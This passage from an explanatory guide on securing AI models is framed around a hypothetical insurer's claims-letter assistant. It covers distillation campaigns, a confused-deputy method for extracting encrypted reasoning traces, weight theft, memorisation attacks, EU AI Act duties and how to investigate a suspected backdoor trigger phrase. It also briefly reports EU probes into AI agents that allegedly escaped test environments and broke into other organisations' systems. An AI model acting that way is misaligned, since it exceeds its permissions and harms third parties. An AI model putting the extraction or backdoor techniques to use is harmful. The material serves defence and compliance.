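| Copied weight files | The thief gets the result of an enormously expensive training run and can remove its refusals | The base model is public, so the loss is the adapter and any customer details in it |
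| An imitation trained on answers | A rival catches up more cheaply | A small loss, since a rival insurer can fine-tune a public model on its own letters |
| Recovered training data | Disputes over copyright and personal data | A breach of customers' confidential information |

The insurer should therefore worry most about its customers' letters. It should guard the adapter mainly because a thief with a copy can try to recover those letters as often as they like.

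### Distillation step by step

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The distiller usually reaches the teacher through its API (application programming interface), a connection that lets a program send requests and receive answers automatically. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The distiller picks a skill, such as fixing errors in programs, and collects thousands of tasks that need it.
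2. Software sends each task to the teacher and stores the answer.
3. The distiller discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. A training program teaches the student to predict the teacher's answers, one token at a time.
5. The distiller tests the student and collects more answers where it is weak.

For each answer, step 4 lowers this loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_S(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

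Here x is the task, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, N is the number of tokens, and p_S is the probability that the student gave to that token. Averaged over many answers, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The distiller can therefore approach the teacher's behaviour without seeing its weights or probabilities.

Many distillers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The teacher can also invent the tasks or grade the attempts.

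The same method has many legitimate uses, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that adversarial distillation often breaks the teacher model's terms of use. How much the student model learns depends partly on how many answers the distiller can get and how much computing power the distiller has for training.

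### 16 million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
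| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers to suit censors |

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. A claims handler who used an AI assistant to draft 50 letters a day would reach that number in under three weeks, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped ordinary customers. Anthropic instead looked for accounts that behaved alike, with shared payment methods, synchronised timing and many similar requests about one narrow skill.

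Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this by using proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

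Anthropic attributes the campaigns "with high confidence", based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It does not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence.

Other companies have made similar claims. Google reported an attack on its Gemini model that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. That averages about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day.

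### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

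The advisory describes several routes to the US models. A provider could look for different signs of each:

| Alleged route | What a provider might notice |
|---|---|
| Accounts on the provider's own API or a cloud platform | New accounts that reach maximum usage at once |
| Resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide who the user is | Many accounts with similar registration or payment details |
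| Premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers | Far more use than one subscriber would need |
| Automatic switching to another route after a block | Related requests that stop at one company and appear at another |

The agencies recommend that US developers improve detection, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. No single company can see a campaign spread across several providers.

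Changing a model's answers to hinder distillation could harm ordinary customers. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a provider might reduce the depth of reasoning or vary the style without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider must first identify which users are researchers or evaluators.

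Suppose the insurer opens an account with a commercial provider and sends 10,000 similar claims emails to compare the provider's model with letters-8b. This could closely resemble distillation. If the provider secretly weakened the model's answers in response, the insurer would base its decision on misleading results. The insurer should therefore tell the provider about a large test beforehand. If it adopts the commercial model, it should rerun a small, fixed set of questions every month to detect changes in quality.

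### How far the accusations hold up

The Chinese government denies the accusations. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1 came out, so DeepSeek cannot have used it to train that version. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and query without a fraudulent account. These problems cast more doubt on the lists of models than on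 the general accusation, which several US companies have made from their own records.

The claim about the "critical core" is harder to establish. The agencies infer it from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much that data improved its model. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that publishers now use in pretraining, but they could matter a lot in later training, where a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour. Settling the question would require comparing a model trained with the data to one trained without it.

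The agencies also believe the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

Several of the accusers have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic uses its account to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. Axios noted in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that a White House memorandum in April made a similar accusation shortly before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions. Lawfare doubted that the US plan would worry Chinese developers much. The accusers' interests are a reason to want more evidence than the accusers have published, though they don't make the accusations false.

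People who treat distillation as a security problem cite two harms. First, a rival gains expensive capabilities cheaply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the timing is dangerous because AI is beginning to speed up AI research, so a country that catches up now could gain further advantages. Second, the distilled model may acquire dangerous skills, such as hacking, without the original's safeguards. This second harm is real but not unique to distillation, since people also remove safeguards from open-weight models that were not illicitly distilled.

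Critics answer that US developers trained on other people's work without asking. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies over this. The objection is strong against a developer who says that learning from somebody else's output is itself theft. It is much weaker against the complaint about fake accounts and disguised locations, because a company that misused training data can still be entitled to decide who uses its servers.

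### Where ordinary use ends

Unauthorised distillation is mathematically indistinguishable from ordinary use, because fine-tuning on any text uses the same loss. The insurer might pay for a commercial model, have it draft 5,000 letters, correct them and train its adapter on the results, which is technically distillation. The insurer would be using one account in its own name to build a tool for its own staff. Whether it may do so depends on the provider's terms, which commonly forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing model.

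A company that opened 5,000 accounts under false names to train a rival model would be in a very different position, because it would lack permission and be deceiving the provider about who it was. The volume of requests is only a clue to distillation, since a large honest customer can send more than a small distiller. The insurer should record which of its training letters a commercial model drafted, and check the provider's terms before training on those letters.

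### OpenAI's campaign and the encrypted reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in a long internal text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary of this text. The full trace is valuable to someone distilling the model because it contains steps that the answer leaves out.

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described on 30 September 2026 an attempt to extract these traces. The attempt began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a known extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, about four each, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users and says it stopped the campaign by 28 July.

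Some operators exploited the way OpenAI handles long conversations. To avoid storing each reasoning trace, OpenAI encrypts it and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. The operators took blocks from one conversation and submitted them in another, where they tried to make a model reveal the contents. OpenAI's system held the key and could be induced to use it for the wrong person, without anyone breaking the encryption. This is a version of the confused deputy problem.

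Outside researchers had found the same kind of flaw. In a paper dated 10 August, they described feeding encrypted traces from leading models to weaker models from the same company, which wrote the traces out in plain text. Tom's Hardware reports that this worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and that the researchers could no longer do it after the companies acknowledged their report. Their findings are good independent evidence that the flaw existed, but they don't show who used it.

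OpenAI attributes a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether everyone involved belonged to a single group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also did not say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

### From 54.0% to 0.2%

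In November OpenAI reported much stronger protection in its newer models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the results of an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses. The average success rates were:

| Reasoning that the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
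| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives the figures for the current request. OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse such requests and added filters that check both the request and the answer. It also tied each encrypted trace to the conversation that produced it (IT之家, *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, in Chinese). If someone alters an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the new models' traces.

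This is a very large improvement. If the 16,000 requests in July had succeeded at the test's rates for earlier reasoning, the old safeguards would have let through about 8,600 and the new ones about 32. The campaign used different methods from the test, so these figures only give a sense of scale. The test results are averages over six attacker models, so the rate for the strongest could be higher. No outside group has confirmed the results. OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

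More importantly, the test measured whether an attacker could recover hidden reasoning, not whether they could distil the model. A distiller can also learn from everything a paying customer is supposed to see.

### Learning from visible answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several defences that change or restrict a teacher's output. The only one that helped much was removing the reasoning, which cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not harm its coding. Coding was a main target of the MiniMax campaign, the largest that Anthropic reported in February.

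Even the benefit in mathematics may not last if the distiller keeps training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real attacker would go on to reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as attacks that obtained the full hidden traces.

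OpenAI's own experiment gave partly similar results. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only its answers, summaries and tool use. The copy that saw the reasoning usually did better at first. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and it fell behind when they had less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

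Hiding the reasoning is still worthwhile, because it makes distillers do more work and may protect the most demanding uses. But a developer that sells useful answers cannot stop them from being useful as training data. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that examine requests in batches might work better than those that protect each answer separately. This fits the campaigns, in which a single account often looked harmless. OpenAI says it acts against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, which shows how easily distillers replace the ones they lose.

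The insurer has an easier task, because only logged-in handlers can query its assistant. If the insurer allowed each handler 200 requests a day, someone who wanted 20,000 answers would need 100 days. By checking its logs for handlers who regularly reached the limit, the insurer would probably find that person long before then.

### Protecting the weight files

Query limits do not stop an intruder who can open the weight files. Encryption protects the files if a disk is stolen, because the thief cannot read the weights without the key. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of its models. However, a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so an intruder who controls the running server may be able to read them from its memory or use the key. Encryption therefore works best when very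 few people and programs can obtain the key.

A second control limits how fast data can leave the network. A file of weights is very large compared with the text that a model normally sends out:

size = number of weights × bytes per weight

At two bytes per weight, a hypothetical frontier model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. If the servers could send out at most 1 megabyte a second, copying it over the network would take about 23 days, which gives the owner a good chance of noticing. The thief could shorten this to under six days by compressing each weight to four bits, though the copy would perform somewhat worse. An employee who copied the model onto a hard drive and carried it out would avoid the limit.

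This control is almost useless for the insurer's adapter. An adapter with 40 million weights takes up 80 megabytes and would take 80 seconds to copy out. The insurer should instead restrict which outside addresses the server can contact and which accounts can read the file.

Hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing, tries to keep the weights secret even on a server that somebody else controls. It works like this:

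1. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. The server's processor sets up a protected area, encrypts its memory and computes a hash of the software inside.
3. The processor signs that hash with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The owner's system releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches approved software.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the server's administrators cannot read them.

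The graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic need similar protection, which some recent chips provide. If the approved software has a flaw, an attacker can still use it to get the weights out. Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. The insurer would gain most from this technology if it ran the adapter on a cloud company's servers and did not want that company's staff to read it. The technology would not prevent distillation, because the model would still answer every permitted query.

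### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who wants the weights. The US research organisation RAND set out five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
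| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At RAND's higher security levels, a developer keeps the weights on a few isolated systems, sharply limits who can access them and relies more on protected hardware. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 would take years to achieve and would need help from national security agencies.

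The levels help a developer choose a target, but they rest on expert judgement about what would "probably" stop an attacker rather than on a record of failed attacks. A company can also meet most of the requirements for a level and still lose its weights through the one it missed. Strict isolation slows researchers, which gives competing companies a reason to accept weaker isolation.

For the insurer, SL3 is a sensible target for the adapter and the letters, because criminal groups and dishonest employees are most likely to want customers' details. SL5 would be a waste of money, because a state that wanted information about a customer would have easier ways to get it than through a model that writes claims letters.

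### Getting the claims letters back out of the adapter

An attacker can try to recover text that a model has memorised by giving it the beginning of a document and seeing whether it continues word for word. A weaker attack, membership inference, only tests whether a particular document was in the training data. Even this could be a breach if all the training documents concerned a sensitive subject, such as suspected fraud.

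In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. OpenAI's models have changed substantially since then, so the result is weak evidence of how its current services would respond. More recent evidence comes from open-weight models like the insurer's, which Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on getting to reproduce memorised text. A thief with the adapter could exploit that memorisation to look for customers' details.

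Larger models memorise more, and any model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. For most of the 40,000 letters, the passages the adapter is most likely to repeat are standard paragraphs that appear in thousands of letters and are not secret. A customer who exchanged 30 letters with the insurer about the same injury would be at greater risk, because the same private facts would appear repeatedly. Removing exact duplicates would not help this customer, since no two of the letters are identical.

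The best protection is to remove identifying details before training, because a model cannot repeat details that were not in its training data. Replacing names, addresses and claim numbers removes the most obvious ones, but an unusual story can still identify someone. For example, a letter about a flood in a lighthouse could identify the owner without a name, so somebody should read the strangest letters and rewrite or drop them.

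The insurer can also measure how much its adapter memorises, with a method that Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Before a trial run of the training, an engineer adds an invented six-digit reference number to a few letters. After training, a program asks how probable the model considers each of the million possible numbers in the same sentence and ranks them from most to least likely:

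exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

If the planted number ranks first, the exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, and an attacker could probably recover the number. If it ranks around 500,000th, the exposure is about 1, as expected by chance. The engineer can plant one number in a single letter and another in 30 letters, to compare the risk to an ordinary customer with the risk to the one in the long dispute. Low exposure is reassuring only for text of the same kind, repeated about as often.

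If the scores are high, the insurer could retrain with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one letter can affect the model. The training program caps the size of each letter's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one letter. For any set of possible results S, the training procedure M must satisfy:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

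A small ε means the adapter would have come out much the same without that letter, and δ is a very small allowance for that guarantee to fail. The noise usually makes the drafts somewhat worse, particularly with a dataset as small as the insurer's.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for a customer with several letters. With ε = 1, one letter can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 2.7. For 30 letters, the limit is e^30, or about 10 trillion, which gives no practical protection. The engineers would have to group the letters by customer and cap each customer's total effect on the weights, which requires more noise or fewer letters from each person. For the few customers with very long disputes, it would be simpler to leave their letters out.

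## Laws, standards, contracts and investigations

An insurer can choose to pin its downloads, sign its adapter and narrow its assistant's permissions. Whether it has to do any of this depends on the law, and its suppliers' obligation to help comes mostly from its contracts.

### What the law can make an organisation answer

A law applies whether or not the insurer agrees to it. A voluntary standard binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. A contract binds only the parties who signed it. If the insurer downloads a free model, it usually gets a licence that sets out what it may do with the model but contains no promises about how the publisher made it.

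| Question | What the law may require | What the insurer can only ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model? | The provider of a high-risk system must identify itself to users. The maker of a general-purpose model names itself in its public training summary | A signature on the files, and the names of contractors who worked on them |
| On what data? | The provider of a high-risk system must document where its data came from. Anyone who trains on personal data needs a lawful basis | Dataset versions, hashes and the results of checks for poisoning |
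| Under which policy limits? | The provider of a high-risk system must state its purpose, its known limitations and how people should oversee it | How the publisher trained and tested the model's refusals |

The strictest duties in the table come from the EU's AI Act and apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. In insurance, these are systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health cover. An assistant that drafts letters about burst pipes is probably not high-risk, so the Act leaves most decisions about securing it to the insurer. Data protection law still requires appropriate security for the letters and claim files.

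The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. A UK insurer with customers in Ireland could therefore have duties under it.

### What Articles 10 and 15 ask for

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it has stood since July. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider must manage, among other things:

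- how it collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody first collected it
- how it labelled, cleaned, updated and combined the data
- what it assumed the data measures
- possible biases that could harm people, and how to reduce them
- gaps that would prevent compliance

Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The insurer's record for a batch of letters would cover much of the first two items. The article is mainly about quality and bias and does not mention hashes or signatures, but it covers some poisoning indirectly, because a letter that falsely reports an inspection is an error in the data.

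Under Article 15, a high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or misleading inputs, or that breach confidentiality.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not name prompt injection. A hidden instruction in an email probably falls under the general duty to resist interference by outsiders, but a provider could dispute whether following such an instruction counts as a vulnerability. The article also sets no minimum level of resilience, so its wording doesn't settle whether a system that obeys 1% of planted instructions is resilient enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte finds shortcomings in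 these provisions and hopes to inform the technical standards that should make them more precise.

### How the duties divide

The Act gives different duties to the maker of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a training summary |
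| Maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Meet Articles 10 and 15, keep technical documentation for ten years and keep logs for at least six months |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, suspend it if it presents a risk and keep logs for at least six months |

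Insurers and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law.

The publisher of letters-8b may not owe the insurer any documentation, because makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the table unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and distribute the model, and the weights and details of the design are public. A model with public weights but a restrictive licence may not qualify.

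The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 floating-point operations, roughly 5% of the threshold. The insurer therefore has a weaker legal right to information about its free model than it would about a closed commercial one.

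If the insurer built a high-risk system on letters-8b, Article 25 would require the insurer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the insurer needs. The article exempts free tools and components but not general-purpose models. A small publisher who gives a model away may still never reply to the insurer.

### When fine-tuning turns a user into a provider

The insurer is the provider of its claims assistant because it assembled the system and put it into service under its own name. It would be the provider even if it had never fine-tuned anything. It has few duties in this role as long as the assistant is not high-risk.

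A company that buys a finished system normally starts as a deployer. Under Article 25 it takes on the duties of a high-risk provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Fine-tuning can be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance. A change of purpose can have the same effect without any training. If the insurer used a letter-writing assistant it had bought to set health insurance premiums, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would have to help with documents and access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

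CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that duties can shift with the degree of modification and control. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that an organisation becomes the provider of the underlying model itself if modifying it takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

The insurer is far below this threshold. If its 40,000 letters average 400 tokens and the training program goes through them three times, it processes 48 million tokens, about one 200,000th of the 10 trillion in the original training. To reach a third, the insurer would have to train on more than 3 trillion tokens.

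### Dates and fines after the July 2026 amendment

The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, its most significant change was to delay many duties for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of makers of general-purpose models. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties and fine the makers |
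| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, credit assessment and health insurance pricing. The earlier date was 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

A high-risk system put into service before the new duties take effect is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This gives companies an incentive to launch early and then avoid improvements, which is bad for security.

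A provider that breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools. The guide still gives August 2026 as the deadline, so such guides are worth checking against the amended text.

### Enforcement against makers of general-purpose models

By late 2026 the European Commission had sent formal requests for information but had not announced a formal investigation. Its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the Commission can use formal powers to demand information, test a model, require changes, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market.

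The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq reports that it contacted the companies with missing training summaries, and also asked makers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Companies must answer, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies, which may not begin until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

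*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the companies win the argument over the Act's reach, the Commission will have much less power over what laboratories do before they release a model.

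### NIST, ETSI and ISO documents

The insurer can follow several published documents on AI security, none of which the AI Act requires it to use.

| Document | Status | Evidence it asks for | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Final version, 2025 | None, because it defines attacks and describes defences | Which attacks matter and which defences are enough |
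| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Security outcomes, such as a current inventory, and no fixed set of records | How to reach each outcome and how to prove it |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | In development since a concept paper of August 2025 | Proof that particular security controls work | Details that each organisation fills in, such as how often to review accounts |
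| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, adopted 8 December 2025 | Inventories, hashes, audit trails, logs, tests and recovery plans | What is "proportionate" or fits the organisation's appetite for risk |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft international standard in 2025 | Guidance on threats and responses, with no requirements for certification | Which of the suggested measures to adopt |

Drafts change, so a contract that refers to one of these documents should name the exact version.

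The Cyber AI Profile helps managers set priorities, and also covers using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as AI assistants and agents. They should suit auditors better, because an auditor can check whether a specific control is in place.

ETSI, a European standards body, has published the most usable list of security requirements for the claims assistant. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles and assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. The insurer would be all three, because it adapted the model, runs it and controls the letters.

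In ETSI's wording, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The division between them leaves some gaps:

| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document how the developer obtained and used it | Record each page's address and the time of collection |
| Logs | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for anomalies |
| Recovery | Write, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |
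| Instructions to the model | Keep an audit trail covering prompts | Log every change to the system prompt |
| Outside suppliers | Assess each supplier before using it | Make sure that the supplier follows the standard |

An insurer could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. A buyer who wants more should make the recommended items contractual obligations.

The standard also requires developers to release hashes so that others can verify the "authenticity" of model components, but a hash alone does not show who made a component.

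If the insurer uses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with its handlers. This rule is sensible for letters-8b because it lets the insurer use the model while making somebody responsible for the decision.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. Complying with the standard is useful evidence of care but does not create a legal presumption that a system meets Article 15.

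### Supplier terms that matter

The insurer has no negotiated contract with the publisher of letters-8b, but it has one with the contractor who cleans its letters. It would also need one with a cloud company or a commercial model provider. Five subjects deserve particular attention:

| Subject | What to ask for | Fallback if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Data use and retention | No training on the insurer's data, and deletion after a stated period, including copies in logs and backups | Remove customers' details before sending anything, or keep the work on the insurer's own servers |
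| Model changes | A fixed version, 60 days' notice of its replacement and a period when both versions are available | Run the same test questions every day and stop using the drafts if the answers shift |
| Records of origin | Parent models, dataset versions, hashes and a signed AIBOM | Accept the records in confidence, or treat the model as undocumented and give it fewer tools |
| Audit | A yearly report from an independent auditor, and a right to inspect records after an incident | Commission independent tests of the service |
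| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours, preserved logs, a named contact and written answers to questions | Keep the insurer's own copy of every request and answer |

The supplier will need an exception for urgent security fixes, which it cannot delay for 60 days, but it should still report them promptly. The clause on model changes should also cover any deliberate weakening of answers for customers the supplier suspects of distillation.

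A right to audit is less useful for a model than for ordinary software, because an auditor cannot find a backdoor by reading the weights. The right to see training records, access logs and test results is more useful.

Existing law supports some of these requests. If a supplier handles personal data on the insurer's behalf, EU and UK data protection law requires the insurer to have a contract that limits what the supplier does with the data, provides for its deletion or return, and allows audits. Insurers established in the EU must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover help during incidents and, for important functions, to include rights of inspection.

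Many contracts don't cover AI incidents. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a contract may not require the vendor to cooperate with a forensic investigation. The insurer should raise this before signing, while it can still choose another vendor.

If a model's maker withholds information that the AI Act requires, a company that has built a system on the model can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to identify themselves, show that they qualify and explain the alleged breach, preferably with evidence. The Commission treats complaints as confidential.

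A complaint may prompt the AI Office to investigate, but it doesn't entitle the insurer to compensation or a quick answer. It would also achieve little against an exempt open-source publisher, whose only duties are the copyright policy and training summary. When the missing information matters, the insurer's most effective response is to use another model.

### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

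Suppose a handler notices that the claims assistant often drafts approvals when an email contains the phrase "full moisture survey attached", even if nothing is attached. To investigate, the insurer needs records that it made before anyone was suspicious:

| Record | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Hashes and dates for each release of the base weights, adapter, tokeniser, encoder, index and system prompt | Exactly what was running when the assistant wrote a draft |
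| The email, attachments, retrieved passages, settings and draft for each request | Whether the result can be repeated |
| Tool requests, including refused ones, with the handler and claim | What the assistant read, changed or sent |
| Changes to the index and system prompt, with the person responsible | Whether somebody altered the assistant's instructions or facts |
| Training batches, cleaning scripts and approvals | Which letters shaped the adapter, and who handled them |
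| Results of past tests | Whether the behaviour is new |

These logs contain personal data, so the insurer should restrict who can read them and, where it doesn't need another copy of a claim file, store only a reference to it. It should also keep the logs where neither the assistant nor its ordinary administrators can edit them.

Six months of logs may not be enough because, as Legal 500 points out, an attacker may poison training data weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour. The release and training records are small, and the insurer should keep them for as long as it uses the adapter or any model trained on its drafts.

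System logs and file checks can show whether somebody replaced the adapter, edited the index or used the mail tool, which quickly rules out several explanations. They cannot show what the weights have learned, but Legal 500 goes too far in suggesting that they are of little help.

### Isolating the assistant and testing each part

The insurer's log shows that the assistant recommended payment in 27 of the last 30 emails containing the phrase, compared with its usual 60%. If the phrase made no difference, a result at least this high would occur about once in 3,200 samples. However, if staff could have noticed any of 500 phrases, each in 30 emails, the chance that at least one would look this suspicious is much higher:

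1 − (1 − 1/3,200)^500 ≈ 0.14

The pattern therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove that there is a backdoor. The team should act before it knows the answer:

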